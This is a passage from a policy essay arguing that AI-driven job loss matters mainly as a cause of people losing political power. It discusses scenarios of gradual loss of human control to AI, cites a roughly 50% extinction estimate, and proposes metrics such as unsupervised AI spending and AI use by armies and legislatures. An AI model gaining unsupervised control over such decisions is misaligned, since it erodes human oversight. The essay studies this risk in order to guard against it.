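Davidson expects people to notice gradual problems and fix them as they appear, with help from AI. Jedlička (2026) goes further in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique. He argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that could slow or reverse the decline, such as protest, new political movements and refusal to use a technology. He considers major social conflict more likely than a gradual decline, and thinks it might begin before the most capable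 systems arrive.

He is right that most people probably wouldn't lose their livelihoods without a fight, but they might not win it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a country which limits AI to protect its citizens may fall behind one that doesn't, so the strongest states could be those whose people have the least power. Automation also weakens the public's means of resistance. A general strike would stop the economy in 2026 but might have little effect in a fully automated country.

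Waiting for problems to appear therefore makes sense only if they appear while people can still do something about them. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI and argues for passing such laws before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. It overstates its case by listing Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, but its argument about timing doesn't depend on that.

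Published judgements of the overall probability differ widely and rest on little evidence. Kulveit and colleagues give no estimate of their own, but they quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who puts the chance of extinction through a gradual handover to AI at about 50%. Davidson clearly thinks the risk is much lower. Nobody can test in advance whether a loss of control would be permanent, because a society that regained control would show only that its own loss hadn't been.

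### Job loss as a cause

In this argument, the catastrophe is people's loss of power, and job loss is one of its causes. Either can happen without the other. A country with strong institutions and widely shared ownership might remain a democracy after most paid work ended, and a ruler might use an automated army to overthrow a democracy even if nearly everyone there still had a job.

People might lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the successful teams are those that leave most judgements to AI, important decisions could reflect human values less and less without any rise in unemployment.

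Whittlestone's claim therefore needs a qualification, because the scale of displacement alone doesn't make it an extreme risk. It becomes one if it removes people's leverage faster than they can secure other kinds of power, such as shares, legal rights and control over the armed forces. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* models displacement in roughly this way, as one event on a path to gradual loss of control, and places much of the risk management after AI enters the economy.

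A risk report can include a possible cause of catastrophe without calling it a catastrophe in itself. Anthropic does this with sabotage, and it already worries that automated research could upset the balance of power within nations. The loss of jobs to AI could upset that balance too, and people who had lost their political influence would struggle to get a remedy enacted.

### What a risk report could measure

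Better evidence could settle part of the dispute. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI from podcast interviews, and found that optimists and pessimists about employment differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, agree that AI will eliminate jobs but disagree about whether the gains will concentrate in few hands and whether displacement will correct itself without new policies, both of which are partly measurable.

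Labour's share of income is the obvious measure to start with, because statisticians already publish it. But *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that a technology that lowered labour's share would raise wages in all twelve industrialised economies it studied. A fall in labour's share can therefore weaken workers' bargaining power even as their pay rises.

A government's dependence on wages for revenue is a more direct measure of the political danger. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. The table shows how the two measures might move together in a country that taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%. Output today is set at 100, and the table leaves out ordinary growth, so any increase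 comes from AI alone. The middle column uses output and labour's share from Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, and the last column is a hypothetical economy close to full automation.

| | Today | Extreme scenario, 2030 | Near-full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 132 | 1,000 |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 45% | 1% |
| Total wages | 60 | 59 | 10 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 18 | 3 |
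| Tax from capital | 6 | 11 | 149 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 75% | 62% | 2% |

This government still depends on its workers even in the extreme scenario. In the last column, it collects more than six times as much tax as today and could easily afford to support everyone, but it would lose little revenue if they all stopped working. Norway's example suggests that a government in that position might still serve its people, so the measure is only a warning sign.

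Neither figure requires a developer's help, but developers could add information that governments lack. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. A developer could report how often its agents make purchases or hiring decisions that no person reviews. It could also report how much police forces, armies and legislatures use its models, in enough detail to show whether officials still make the decisions.

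Those last figures might matter more than any count of jobs. Voters would have time to respond if labour's share of income fell to 45% while people still ran the courts and the army, but they might not if governments automated the army first, even with unemployment at 4%.
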